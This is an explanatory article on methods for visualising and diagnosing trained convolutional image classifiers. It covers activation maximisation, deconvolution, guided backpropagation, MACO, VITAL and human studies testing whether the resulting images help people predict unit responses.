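# Visualising the filters of a convolutional network and diagnosing the trained network: what each can and cannot show

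## Convolutional networks and the two ways of studying them after training

A convolutional neural network is an artificial neural network used mainly to process images. It passes the pixels of a picture through a series of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic on the output of the layer before it, and produces a score for each thing the picture might show. Engineers choose the number and size of the layers, but an automatic training procedure uses labelled examples to set the weights, the millions of numbers that determine what each layer computes. A trained network can therefore classify photographs very well even when its makers have little idea what its inner parts respond to.

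Researchers have traditionally studied trained convolutional networks in two ways. In visualisation, they make or collect images that show what some part of the network responds to. In diagnosis, they test the network to learn what information its layers hold, what it uses to produce its outputs and where it makes errors. Both are post hoc, meaning they are applied after training and do not change it.

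### From pixels to a class score

An image enters the network as a block of numbers. InceptionV1, an image classifier used in much of this research, takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so each image has 150,528 numbers. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced the network as GoogLeNet, and it set a new record in that year's main image-recognition contest.

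The basic working part is the filter, a small array of learned weights. CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, a set of notes for a Stanford University course, gives the example of a first-layer filter 5 pixels wide, 5 pixels high and 3 colours deep, which has 75 weights. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, sums the 75 products and adds one more learned number, the bias. It then usually replaces a negative result with zero, a step that goes by the name of ReLU. For a patch with pixel values *x* and a filter with weights *w* and bias *b*:

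activation = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₇₅*x*₇₅ + *b*)

The activation measures how well the patch matches the filter. For example, a filter detects one kind of vertical edge if its weights are positive in the left half, negative in the right half, and sum to zero. With a bias of zero, this filter gives a high activation for a patch that is bright on the left and dark on the right, and an activation of zero for an evenly grey patch.

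The network slides the same filter across the whole image and records the activation at every position. The resulting grid is the filter's feature map. If an image *W* pixels wide has *P* zeros added on each side, and the filter is *F* pixels wide and moves *S* pixels at a time, the map is (*W* − *F* + 2*P*)/*S* + 1 positions wide. For example, a 3-pixel filter moving one pixel at a time over a 7-pixel image with no added zeros gives a map 5 positions wide.

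Using one set of weights at every position saves a lot of storage. The first layer of AlexNet, the network that won the same contest in 2012, has 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels, each producing a 55 by 55 feature map. The layer has 34,944 learned numbers with sharing and would have 105,705,600 without it, according to CS231n. Sharing also means that a filter that detects an edge in one corner detects the same edge everywhere else.

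A filter and its feature map together make up a unit, also called a channel. Some writers instead use "unit" for a single position in a feature map, which *Feature Visualization* (Olah et al., 2017) calls a "neuron" to distinguish it from the whole channel. All positions in a map share their weights, so it usually makes sense to study them as one thing.

Each layer has many units, and a filter in the second layer spans all the feature maps of the first. If the first layer has 20 maps, a second-layer filter of 3 by 3 positions has 3 × 3 × 20 = 180 weights, nine for each first-layer map. In a plain stack of layers, every unit is therefore connected to all the units in the layer before and all the units in the layer after. Between some layers, the network also shrinks the maps by pooling, for example by keeping only the largest activation in each small block.

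InceptionV1 has 22 layers with learned weights. The first has 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, whose maps measure 112 by 112. Most of the later ones belong to modules in which filters of 1 by 1, 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 positions work side by side. By the last module the network has 1,024 maps, each only 7 by 7. It averages every map down to a single number, and a final layer turns the 1,024 averages into 1,000 class scores. The score for a class such as "zebra" is a weighted sum:

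zebra score = *b* + *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₂₄*a*₁₀₂₄

where *a*₁ is the average activation of the first unit, *w*₁ is the weight of its connection to "zebra", and *b* is again a bias. A last step, the softmax, converts the 1,000 scores into probabilities that add up to one.

One more concept concerns how much of the picture a unit can draw on. The receptive field of an activation is the region of the input that can affect it. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, has a small worked case: a 2-by-2 filter on a 3-by-3 image gives a 2-by-2 map, and a second 2-by-2 filter reduces that map to one number. That number depends directly on four activations and, through them, on all nine pixels. As Luo and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain, the field grows in theory linearly with the number of layers. This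 is how a late unit can respond to a whole animal when no single filter is more than a few positions wide. The theoretical field is an upper limit, though, and the region that matters in practice is usually smaller. (Some writers use the term for the patch of the previous layer that a filter covers. Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, do so, and call the region of the original image the "effective" receptive field.)

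### Where the weights come from

Before training, the weights are small random numbers and the scores are meaningless. The training procedure feeds in labelled images and measures how far the scores are from the correct labels. It then works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats the process many times. Nobody specifies what a particular filter should detect.

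Most of the networks in this literature were trained on labelled images from ImageNet, which held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 concepts in August 2014. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly contest built on it, which AlexNet and InceptionV1 entered. The contest used 1,000 classes, and the 2012 edition had 1,431,167 annotated images. The photographs came from Flickr and other search engines, and each had a single label for the classification task, even if it showed other things. A network can reduce its training error by using anything in the picture that helps to predict the label, including the background.

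Training on such data produces a fairly regular progression. Units in the first layer come to respond to edges and blotches of colour, later ones to textures and to patterns such as honeycombs or wheels, and the outputs to whole classes. Researchers learned this by studying networks after training. The description is too coarse to show much about what any particular unit among the hundreds in a late layer responds to.

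### Visualisation and diagnosis

The pairing of the two terms comes from researchers who were proposing something else. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, changed the training procedure so that each filter in a late layer would settle on one part of one kind of object. To mark off what was new, they contrasted this with "conventional off-line visualization" and with "diagnosis" of networks that had already finished training. Two of the three then gave the terms fuller definitions in a survey. For Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, visualisation mainly means synthesising the image that maximises the score of a given unit, or converting a layer's feature maps back into an image. Diagnosis goes further, to gain insight into the features that the network encodes. They list five kinds:

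- Some studies take a global view of a network's features, looking at what each filter means, how well the features transfer to other tasks, and how different categories are distributed among the activations.
- Attribution methods pick out the regions of an input image that contribute most to a given output.
- Other researchers look for a network's vulnerable points by computing adversarial examples.
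- A fourth group analyses the space of activations to find gaps in what the network has learned, or otherwise to refine its features.
- The last kind is the search for bias, where a network relies on something that merely tends to accompany its target, such as the eyes in a photograph of a face when the task is to detect lipstick.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often invisibly to a human viewer, so that the network's answer changes. Given an image *x*, the search is for the smallest change *δ* that makes the network assign *x* + *δ* to a different class from *x*.

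Even the researchers who distinguished visualisation from diagnosis apply the distinction loosely. Zhang and Zhu remark that attribution, their second kind of diagnosis, is "similar to the visualization of CNNs". The 2017 paper cites Grad-CAM, a well-known attribution method, as visualisation in its introduction and as diagnosis a page later. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a longer version of that work, classes Network Dissection, a method for labelling units, as diagnosis in its introduction and as network visualisation in its review of earlier research.

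Olah and colleagues divide the field differently, into feature visualisation, which generates examples of what a network or part of it responds to, and attribution, which studies what part of an example is responsible for the network's response. They warn that these terms were not standardised, and that attribution had also been called "feature visualization".

The muddle arises partly because many of these methods use the same computation, which works backwards from a number inside the network to find how each pixel affects it. Researchers can use the result to adjust an image until a unit responds strongly, which is visualisation, or until the network gives a wrong answer, which produces an adversarial example and counts as diagnosis. Olah and colleagues report that if nothing constrains the visualisation procedure, the image fills up with noise-like patterns that seem closely related to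 adversarial examples. A method's name is therefore a poor guide to what its results are evidence of, and it is more useful to look at which side of a unit the method examines.

### What a unit is and what it does

A unit has incoming and outgoing connections. The incoming connections, together with all the layers below, determine which images activate it strongly. This is the unit's selectivity, or the pattern it encodes. The weights up to that point are enough to compute the unit's activation for any image, without the layers above.

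A unit's outgoing connections carry its activation to later layers. The unit's role, or what it *does*, is the effect of that activation on those layers and on the class scores. The role depends on the outgoing weights and everything downstream of them.

Neuroscientists encountered the same distinction decades earlier. Their standard way to study a single neuron is to find its receptive field, which they often define as the stimulus the neuron responds to most. Computer scientists use the term more narrowly. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, for example, found that certain cells in the visual cortex respond best to edges at particular angles. The review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) treats synthesising images that maximally activate an artificial unit as another form of receptive-field analysis. If that is right, doubts about what receptive fields can establish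 also apply to visualisation.

Lehky and Sejnowski's *Network model of shape-from-shading* (1988) is the classic statement of such doubts. They trained a small network to work out the curvature of a surface from its shading, and its units developed receptive fields surprisingly similar to those of cortical neurons that most researchers took for edge or bar detectors. They concluded that it is difficult to deduce a neuron's function from its receptive field without also considering its connections to neurons at later stages, which they called its "projective field".

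*Neural Network Models of Visual Processing* (Sejnowski and Lehky, 1987) describes a network with 122 input units, 27 units in a middle layer and 24 output units, trained on 2,000 images of curved surfaces. The images contained no sharp boundaries, so there were no object edges to detect, yet most of the middle units developed the oriented receptive fields of a textbook edge detector. Through their outgoing connections, some units mainly influenced the outputs for the direction of the curvature, while others mainly influenced those that separated convex from concave surfaces. The function of a middle unit became clear only when the two researchers examined where its output went. They also found that about 20 middle units were enough, and that they could remove the surplus ones without any change in performance.

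This is good evidence that a unit's selectivity can mislead researchers about its function, because they knew what the network's task was. But the projective field was unusually easy to read, because the network had a single middle layer and its makers had decided in advance what each output unit would stand for. In InceptionV1, only the units that feed the final layer connect directly to outputs with known meanings. The outgoing weights of an earlier unit lead to other units, whose patterns and roles researchers still have to work out.

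A made-up case shows how completely the two properties can come apart. Take two units, A and B, that feed the final layer of a classifier. Their incoming connections are the same, so they have the same activation on every possible image. Both respond to stripes, and on a certain photograph of a zebra both have an average activation of 5. The weight from A to the "zebra" score is 2, and the weight from B is 0. Their contributions to the score are then:

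A: 2 × 5 = 10
B: 0 × 5 = 0

A researcher cannot tell A and B apart from any image that depicts their responses, because a picture synthesised to excite A excites B equally, and the same photographs activate both units most. Yet switching A off lowers the zebra score by 10, while switching B off leaves it unchanged. Under the softmax, a drop of 10 cuts the odds of "zebra", relative to any class whose score stays the same, by a factor of *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000. B may still have a large weight to "tiger", but the researcher would find that out only by looking at the tiger score.

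Two units can also have the same effect on the score while responding to different things. Suppose a third unit, C, responds to dry grass, with an activation of 5 on the same photograph and a weight of 2 to "zebra". Switching off C lowers the score by 10, as switching off A does. From these two drops alone, a researcher would know that both units matter to the answer, but could not tell that one responds to the animal and the other to the ground.

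## Making images that excite a unit

Researchers can find out what excites a unit by running a large collection of photographs through the network and keeping those that activate the unit most strongly, called its natural exemplars. They can also construct a new image that excites the unit, which is called activation maximisation. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces this second method to a 2009 report by Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and two colleagues.

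### Activation maximisation step by step

During training, the images stay the same and the weights change. In activation maximisation, the weights stay the same and the image changes. The steps are:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run it through the network and record the activation of the chosen unit.
3. Work backwards through the network to compute the gradient. For each number in the image, this gives how much the activation would rise if that number rose slightly.
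4. Change every number a little in the direction that raises the activation.
5. Repeat from step 2, often for a thousand steps or more.

If *x*ₜ is the image after *t* steps, *a*(*x*ₜ) is the activation and ε is a small step size, then:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + ε · ∂*a*/∂*x*ₜ

A first-layer filter is the easiest case. Its activation is a weighted sum of pixel values, so as long as the activation is above zero, the gradient for each pixel is that pixel's weight. Every step adds a faint copy of the filter to the patch, so a vertical-edge filter produces a patch that is bright on one side and dark on the other. In later layers the gradient depends on the current image, because each ReLU blocks some paths and leaves others open. Researchers therefore have to recompute it at every step, and the procedure may settle on an image that excites the unit more than similar images do, but less than the best possible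 image would.

*Feature Visualization* lists several possible targets. Maximising the activation at one position shows the pattern in one place, while maximising a whole channel tends to repeat it across the image. Olah and colleagues used the channel target for most of their pictures. Exciting an entire layer at once produces the hallucinatory DeepDream images. The target can also be the score of an output class.

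When maximising a class, it matters whether the target is the class's score or the probability that the softmax computes from the scores. Suppose a network has only two classes, "zebra" and "horse", and an image gives both a score of 5, so each has a probability of 50%. Changing the image so that the horse score drops to 0 raises the probability of "zebra" to 99.3% without making the image more zebra-like. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, maximise scores for this reason. Olah and colleagues also got better images by maximising scores, but they suspect the reason may just be that the softmax makes optimisation harder.

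An image that maximises the score for "hartebeest" is likely to excite the "impala" unit strongly too, since the two antelopes look alike. To show what is unique about a unit, Nguyen and colleagues recommend applying a softmax across its layer, so that the image must excite that unit more than the others.

### Where the noise comes from, and how researchers suppress it

Images made without constraints are often too noisy to recognise. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an image made to excite the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet. The network classifies the image as a bell pepper, but a person sees only high-frequency noise, patterns that change sharply from one pixel to the next.

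Olah and colleagues do not fully understand why this happens, but they think pooling and filters that move more than one pixel at a time are an important part of the explanation. For example, a filter 3 pixels wide that moves 2 pixels at a time along a row covers pixels 1 to 3, then pixels 3 to 5, and so on. Pixel 3 therefore affects two activations and pixel 4 only one. The gradient alternates in the same way, and in two dimensions this produces a checkerboard that builds up in the image step by step.

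Some of what looks like noise in these images may be part of what the unit responds to. Zhu and Cangelosi point to earlier evidence that networks can classify images correctly using fine detail that people cannot make out. Removing the apparent noise would then make the picture clearer but less complete.

The usual remedy is to add a regulariser, *R*, that is large for unnatural images:

*x*\* = arg max [*a*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*)]

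Here *x*\* is the image that maximises the expression in brackets, and λ sets how heavily to penalise unnaturalness. A common choice for *R* is total variation, which adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 has a total variation of 4, whereas 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. Blurring the image slightly at each step has a similar effect. But both methods penalise real edges as well as noise, as the second row shows, so some researchers use a filter that smooths an image while preserving its edges.

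Another remedy is to shift, rotate and rescale the image at random before each step. This gives little advantage to a pattern that excites the unit only when its pixels line up exactly with the filter positions. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps for each image. At every step they shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

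Olah and colleagues also had the procedure adjust the image's Fourier components instead of its pixels. These components are waves that add up to the image, from broad ones that span the whole picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. Adjusting the waves, scaled so that all frequencies have equal energy, makes it easier to change broad shapes than fine texture. The images were better and developed faster, but the researchers could not tell whether the change steers the procedure towards different images or only speeds it up.

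These remedies do little to improve a picture's layout. An image made for "bell pepper" may contain scattered pieces of shiny green skin and no whole pepper. Nguyen and colleagues think the network might have learned only the local parts. However, the scattering might also be a by-product of changing pixels one at a time, since adding another patch of skin is an easy way to raise the score.

Nguyen and others tried to fix this in 2016 with a learned image generator. They trained a second network, *G*, to turn a code of 4,096 numbers into a realistic picture. Its training task was to reverse one of CaffeNet's late layers, so that the layer's activations for a photograph would give back something close to the photograph. They then searched for the code *h* whose picture most excites the unit:

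*h*\* = arg max [*a*(*G*(*h*)) − *R*(*h*)]

The procedure is now limited to images the generator can produce. The results had natural colours and whole objects, and looked a lot like the nine photographs that excite each unit most.

Suppose the generator draws a beak on every bird. A unit that responds only to feathers would get a picture of a bird with a beak, and a viewer could not tell from the picture that the beak came from the generator. Olah and colleagues describe a spectrum from no constraint, which gives adversarial noise, to natural exemplars, which are fully realistic but bring back misleading correlations. As a method's images become more realistic, it becomes harder to tell which parts come from the network under study.

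The choice of regulariser also creates a subtler selection effect. In an essay on the method, Explainable Intelligent Systems point out that researchers keep a new regulariser if it makes the images more intelligible to them. It would therefore be circular to treat intelligible images as evidence that networks consist of intelligible units. This objection seems right about the general claim, but it is less damaging to a hypothesis about a specific unit, because researchers can check that hypothesis against photographs that were not used to make the image.

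### Synthetic images and natural exemplars

Photographs that excite a unit leave it unclear what in them matters. Nguyen and colleagues note that a unit that responds to a picture of a bird on a branch could be responding to either one. Adding more photographs does not always help, because birds and branches often appear together. When an image is optimised from noise, a pattern appears in it only because it raised the activation, apart from what the regulariser contributes. The main argument for optimisation in *Feature Visualization* is that it separates the causes of a response from things that merely accompany them. Researchers can also ask for images that no dataset contains, such as one that excites two units at once.

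Natural exemplars are also varied, and they can cover the whole range of a unit's activations, including the moderate ones. Optimisation normally gives one extreme case, and running it again from different noise often produces a similar image.

To get more varied images, Olah and colleagues made several at once and added a term to the objective that penalises similarity between them. The term compares the images by how strongly each pair of units in the layer responds at the same positions.

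A single synthetic image can be misleading about what a unit detects. For unit 143 in mixed4a, one of InceptionV1's middle layers, the ordinary synthetic image has two eyes and downward-curving edges. A researcher who saw only that image might conclude that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. When Olah and colleagues generated varied images, some had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards. They revised the hypothesis to fur texture and checked it against natural exemplars, which were broadly consistent with it and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

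The spoon is the most informative picture because it has no head, whereas photographs of dogs fit both hypotheses. The check was informal: the researchers looked at the exemplars but didn't measure how well either hypothesis predicted the unit's activation. They also checked only the unit's selectivity, not whether later layers use the unit to recognise dogs. The variety term, which pushes the images to differ, can introduce unrelated details, such as stray eyes, or make the images differ in unnatural ways.

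### Deconvolution

Some methods start from a real image and work backwards. The best known is deconvolution. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used it to show which part of a photograph had produced a particular activation. They ran the photograph through the network, chose one activation, and set all the others in that layer to zero. Then they moved back towards the pixels, one layer at a time:

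- *Unpooling.* On the way up, the method records where max-pooling found the largest activation in each block. On the way down, it puts the values back in those places.
- *Rectification.* It replaces negative values with zero, as the ReLU does on the way up.
- *Filtering.* It applies the same filters flipped vertically and horizontally, which spreads each value back over the patch it came from.

For each feature map, Zeiler and Fergus displayed reconstructions of the nine strongest activations from a set of photographs, with the matching image patches beside them. The patches for one map in the fifth layer seemed to have little in common. The reconstructions showed that the map was responding to grass in the background, not to the objects in front.

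Zeiler and Fergus tested their reconstructions by sliding a grey square over a photograph. Covering the region that appeared in a reconstruction sharply reduced the feature map's activity, so the reconstruction did show the part of the photograph that excited the map. The same test showed that the classifier doesn't necessarily rely on what excites the most active feature map. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to text on the car, but the probability of the correct class depended most on the wheel.

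Zeiler and Fergus also used their pictures to improve a network. In AlexNet's first layer, they found filters for very high and very low frequencies but few in between. The pictures of the second layer contained artefacts, which they attributed to the first-layer filters moving 4 pixels at a time. They reduced the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and the step from 4 pixels to 2. The changed network left the correct class out of its five best guesses for 16.5% of validation images, compared with 18.1% for their own copy of AlexNet.

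This is a rare case in which looking at units led directly to a better design. It is weaker evidence for deconvolution in particular, because first-layer filters act on pixels and anyone can display them as small images without a special method. The new network also had denser connections in its middle layers than AlexNet, which may account for some of the gain.

### What survives in an untrained network

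The sharpness of deconvolution's pictures turned out to be a poor guide to what they show. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reported that the method failed to give sharp images for the higher layers of a network without max-pooling, and introduced a variant that became known as guided backpropagation. As *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains, methods in this family differ mainly in how they pass a signal back through the layers. The important differences are at the ReLU:

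| Method | The signal passes back through a ReLU if |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient (saliency map) | the unit was active on the way up |
| Deconvolution | the signal itself is positive |
| Guided backpropagation | both conditions hold |

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that in an untrained network with random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class the researcher selects. This happens because the average of many random filters that respond positively to an image patch looks like the patch. Each of these filters partly matches the patch, and their differences in all other directions cancel out. For filters of 3 by 3 positions and 3 colours, about a thousand are enough for a close match.

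Their experiments agreed with the theory. They built a small untrained network with 256 filters and gave it a photograph of a tabby cat. Guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, while deconvolution and the plain gradient produced noise. After they added max-pooling, deconvolution produced a recognisable picture too, because the recorded positions of the maxima carry information about the photograph.

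Deconvolution and guided backpropagation recover only part of the input image, because trained networks filter out some patches, such as ones without edges. What they recover still has little to do with the network's answer. In VGG-16, a classifier from 2014, the pictures from both methods barely changed when Nie and colleagues selected a different class, and measurements on 10,000 images confirmed this. They also altered a photograph of a panda so that the network classified it as a "busby", a kind of fur hat. The plain gradient changed considerably, but deconvolution and guided backpropagation gave almost the same pictures as before.

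Nie and colleagues' result does not overturn the finding about grass, because they worked back from class scores, whereas Zeiler and Fergus started from single activations inside the network. The test with the grey square still supports using the method to locate what excites a feature map. But a crisp picture is not evidence of what a network has learned if an untrained network also produces one.

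### Inverting a whole layer

Inversion asks what a layer as a whole retains about an image. Given a photograph *x*₀ and the layer's activations *f*(*x*₀), the aim is to find another image with nearly the same activations:

*x*\* = arg min [‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*₀)‖² + λ*R*(*x*)]

The search again starts from noise and follows the gradient. The layer has discarded the details that differ between *x*\* and the photograph, or at least does not need them to produce those activations. *Readout Representation* (2025) reports that reconstructions from the early and middle layers of the classifier VGG19 remained faithful even after the researchers substantially disturbed the activations.

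An up-convolutional network can also turn a layer's activations back into pixels, without a new search for every image. Its layers enlarge feature maps instead of shrinking them, and researchers train it on many photographs. The generator of 2016 was a network of this kind. It is fast, but it fills in missing detail with whatever was typical of its training images, and nothing guarantees that its output would produce the original activations. Both methods describe a whole layer rather than a single unit. They can show that a layer still contains information about colour, for example, but not which units carry it or whether later layers use it.

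### MACO

The recipe in *Feature Visualization* worked well on InceptionV1 but poorly on larger, newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that the images it produced for a vision transformer had far too much energy in the high frequencies compared with photographs. A vision transformer is a type of classifier that replaces sliding filters with another mechanism.

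Their method, MACO, addresses this by fixing the magnitude of each wave in the image at its average over ImageNet and adjusting only the phases. A wave's magnitude is its strength, and its phase determines where its crests fall. MACO adjusts phase because people recognise objects mainly from it. The method needs no *R* or λ, and the only random alterations at each step are cropping and added noise.

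Other networks recognised these images more often than images made with the older method. When Fel and colleagues made images for the classes of the network ResNetV2, VGG16 assigned 90% of them to the intended class, compared with 20% for the older method. People who saw the new images also predicted a network's responses better than people who saw none.

However, the response was weaker. In a test on another vision transformer, removing the cropping and the noise raised the average class score from about 5 to 11.7, but made the images less like real photographs of the class. Fel and colleagues acknowledge a related limit: if a network relies on something unnatural, a faithful picture may have to depart from the frequencies of natural images, which MACO does not allow.

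### VITAL

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until the activations in several layers have the same distribution as they do for about 50 reference images, instead of maximising the activation. For a class, the references are random training photographs of that class. For an inner unit, they are the small image patches that activate it most.

VITAL sorts the activations of the new image and the reference images before comparing them. Suppose a feature map has the activations 5, 1 and 3 on the new image, and 2, 9 and 4 on the references. VITAL pairs the largest with the largest and so on, which sets targets of 9, 2 and 4. The mean squared difference is (16 + 1 + 1)/3 = 6, and the procedure changes the image to reduce it. The comparison ignores where high activations occur but is affected by how many there are. An image that repeats a dog's ear twenty times has too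 many compared with the references, so the method discourages the repetition that is common in other synthetic images.

Görgün and colleagues compared the methods on ResNet50, a widely used convolutional classifier. They also used CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures to text, to classify the images.

| Images for ImageNet classes | MACO | VITAL | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 gives the intended class | 29.4% | 99.9% | – |
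| CLIP gives the intended class | 12.9% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| Statistical distance from real photographs (FID) | 361 | 59 | – |

Another test compared synthetic images for 90 inner units of ResNet50 with the 50 photographs that excite each unit most. A MACO image gave a stronger activation than one of these photographs about 26% of the time, compared with about 56% for a VITAL image, even though only MACO tries to maximise the activation.

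In the main user study, 58 people rated how well images fitted a class name, rated how well images of inner units matched the patches that excite those units, and described other images in their own words. On both rating tasks, VITAL's images received roughly ten times as many scores of 4 or 5 out of 5 as those from competing methods. The descriptions of VITAL's images were also closer to the correct class.

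These results show that VITAL's images are much easier to recognise. How much they reveal about a unit is less clear, because the target comes from natural images. For an inner unit, VITAL builds a picture from the statistics of the patches that excite the unit most, and in the second task people judged whether the picture resembled such patches. A high rating means that the picture summarises the patches well, but it can also include features that are common in them and don't excite the unit. If the patches that excite a beak detector usually contain grass, the target statistics will reflect the grass too.

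Görgün and colleagues recognise this problem and, for inner units, weight each earlier activation by an attribution score, which estimates how much it contributed to the unit's response. This should remove the grass if the scores are right. Separating causes from correlates then depends on the attribution method, whereas in activation maximisation it depended on the optimisation.

In their appendix, adding 20 images from outside a class to its reference set reduced the share of pictures that CLIP recognised from 66.6% to 47.3%. ResNet50 still assigned over 99.8% of the pictures to the intended class, so its near-perfect score is weak evidence that the pictures are right.

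The appendix reports a second study, in which 42 people predicted which of two partly covered photographs would excite a unit more. For inner units, they were right 95% of the time with VITAL's images and 89% of the time with MACO's. This is better evidence than the ratings, because resemblance alone doesn't make an answer correct. However, the study covered only nine inner units, and Görgün and colleagues report no comparison group that answered without seeing any generated images.

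### Image generators and learned features

The older methods are still used, often on new targets. *SALVE* (2025) starts from noise and applies total variation and random transformations, but it targets directions (weighted combinations of units) that a separate network has picked out. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to visualise the group of units behind a prediction. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) extends activation maximisation to the inside of diffusion models, which generate pictures from noise.

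Researchers also use diffusion models to study other networks. *DEXTER* (2025) adjusts the words of a text prompt until Stable Diffusion, an image generator, produces pictures that excite the chosen units. The pictures are realistic, but the method controls them only through the prompt. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object that text cannot carry all the visual information that activates a feature.

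Their alternative uses the activation to guide the diffusion model directly. They look for a whole distribution of images instead of one best image, and require it to stay as close as possible to natural images while reaching a given average activation. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of image *x* among natural images, the solution is:

*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) · exp(β*a*(*x*))

With β = 0, this gives ordinary natural images. With β = 1, an image with an activation of 5 becomes about 148 times more likely relative to one with an activation of 0. The most probable image under this formula is the one that maximises *a*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*) when *R*(*x*) = −log *p*(*x*) and λ = 1/β. Older regularisers such as total variation and blurring are therefore, in effect, rough guesses at how improbable an image is.

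Zhou and colleagues apply the same reasoning to real photographs. Selecting every photograph above an activation cut-off tends to give many that are only just above it, and a small change in the cut-off can replace a lot of them. In a simple two-dimensional simulation, with the same average activation for both methods, a cut-off moved the distribution 0.62 from its starting point on a scale from 0 to 1, and their own rule moved it 0.51.

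The mathematics assumes that *p* is known, but Zhou and colleagues have to take it from a diffusion model, which has its own biases and gaps. If that model seldom generates grass without animals, its samples for a grass detector will probably contain animals.

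## Experiments in which people predict a unit's response

If an image explains what excites a unit, a person who has studied the image should be able to say which of two new images excites the unit more. Guessing gives the right answer half the time, so a score well above 50% suggests that the person learned something about the unit from the image. Researchers can check each answer by measuring the unit's response to both new images, whereas they have no such check for a viewer's impression that a picture is clear or realistic.

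In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues were the first to test how well people can predict the responses of units inside a network. Participants in earlier studies had answered questions only about a network's final decisions.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues used InceptionV1 and made their synthetic images with the method from *Feature Visualization*. In the fullest version of the task, a participant saw nine reference images that excite a unit strongly on one side of the screen and nine that excite it least on the other. Between them were two ImageNet photographs, one from each extreme of the unit's activations. The participant picked the photograph they thought excited the unit strongly, rated their confidence, and then learned the right answer.

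The reference images were synthetic in some trials and natural exemplars in others. In the first experiment, the 10 participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with exemplars. Without any reference images, they were close to chance. They were also more confident with exemplars than with synthetic images, and gave their correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. The researchers had included the exemplars as a simple baseline, and the result surprised them.

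The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 participants, who scored 72% with synthetic images and 91% with exemplars. When participants saw only one reference image, they scored 65% with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph. Lay people did about as well as people who had worked with convolutional networks.

Critics had suspected that the synthetic images in publications come from unusually clear units. Borowski and colleagues compared units chosen for their clarity with randomly chosen ones and found a small difference, which was not statistically significant. But with 10 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

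The 82% accuracy shows that synthetic images carry information that people can use. It is close to a best case, because the researchers deliberately took the test photographs from the extremes. A correct choice also does not prove that the participant understood the unit. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised when participants found the right photograph, and did not know how the participants had done it.

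### Covering part of a photograph

Suppose a unit responds to beaks, and all its exemplars show birds. A participant who wrongly concludes that the unit responds to feathers will still choose a photograph of a bird over one of a car. The task therefore cannot distinguish people who know what causes the activation from people who only know what tends to accompany it. Yet the main argument for synthetic images was that they separate the cause from what accompanies it.

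Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task to test that argument. They took a photograph that strongly excites a unit of InceptionV1 and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels with a uniform colour. They tried different positions for the square and kept the two copies that produced the lowest and highest activations. Participants saw both copies and had to say which one excited the unit more.

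For the beak detector, the beak might be hidden in one copy and a wing in the other. The participant who thinks the unit detects feathers is now likely to choose wrongly. If synthetic images isolate the causes of a unit's response, people who have seen them should be better at predicting how the response changes when one of those causes is hidden.

The study involved 323 crowdworkers and had five conditions, with 50 people in each. Participants saw one of the following:

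- no reference images
- nine synthetic images
- nine natural exemplars
- five exemplars and four synthetic images
- exemplars with everything blurred except the patch that mattered most to the unit

Crowdworkers scored 60% without reference images, 67% to 68% with synthetic ones, and 66% to 67% in the other three conditions. Two of the researchers who designed the test also took it, and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher.

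People scored above 50% without references because they can guess sensibly which part of a photograph matters. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object uncovered gives 63%, as does always choosing the copy in which the square hides the patch with less contrast. Neither rule requires any knowledge of the unit, yet people who saw the reference images scored only about 4 points higher than either rule.

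This is good evidence against a large practical advantage for synthetic images, though they may still contain causal information that people cannot extract. The task also left limited room for improvement, because the fixed-size square could miss part of what excited the unit and the two copies sometimes differed little in activation. People tended to do better when the difference was larger.

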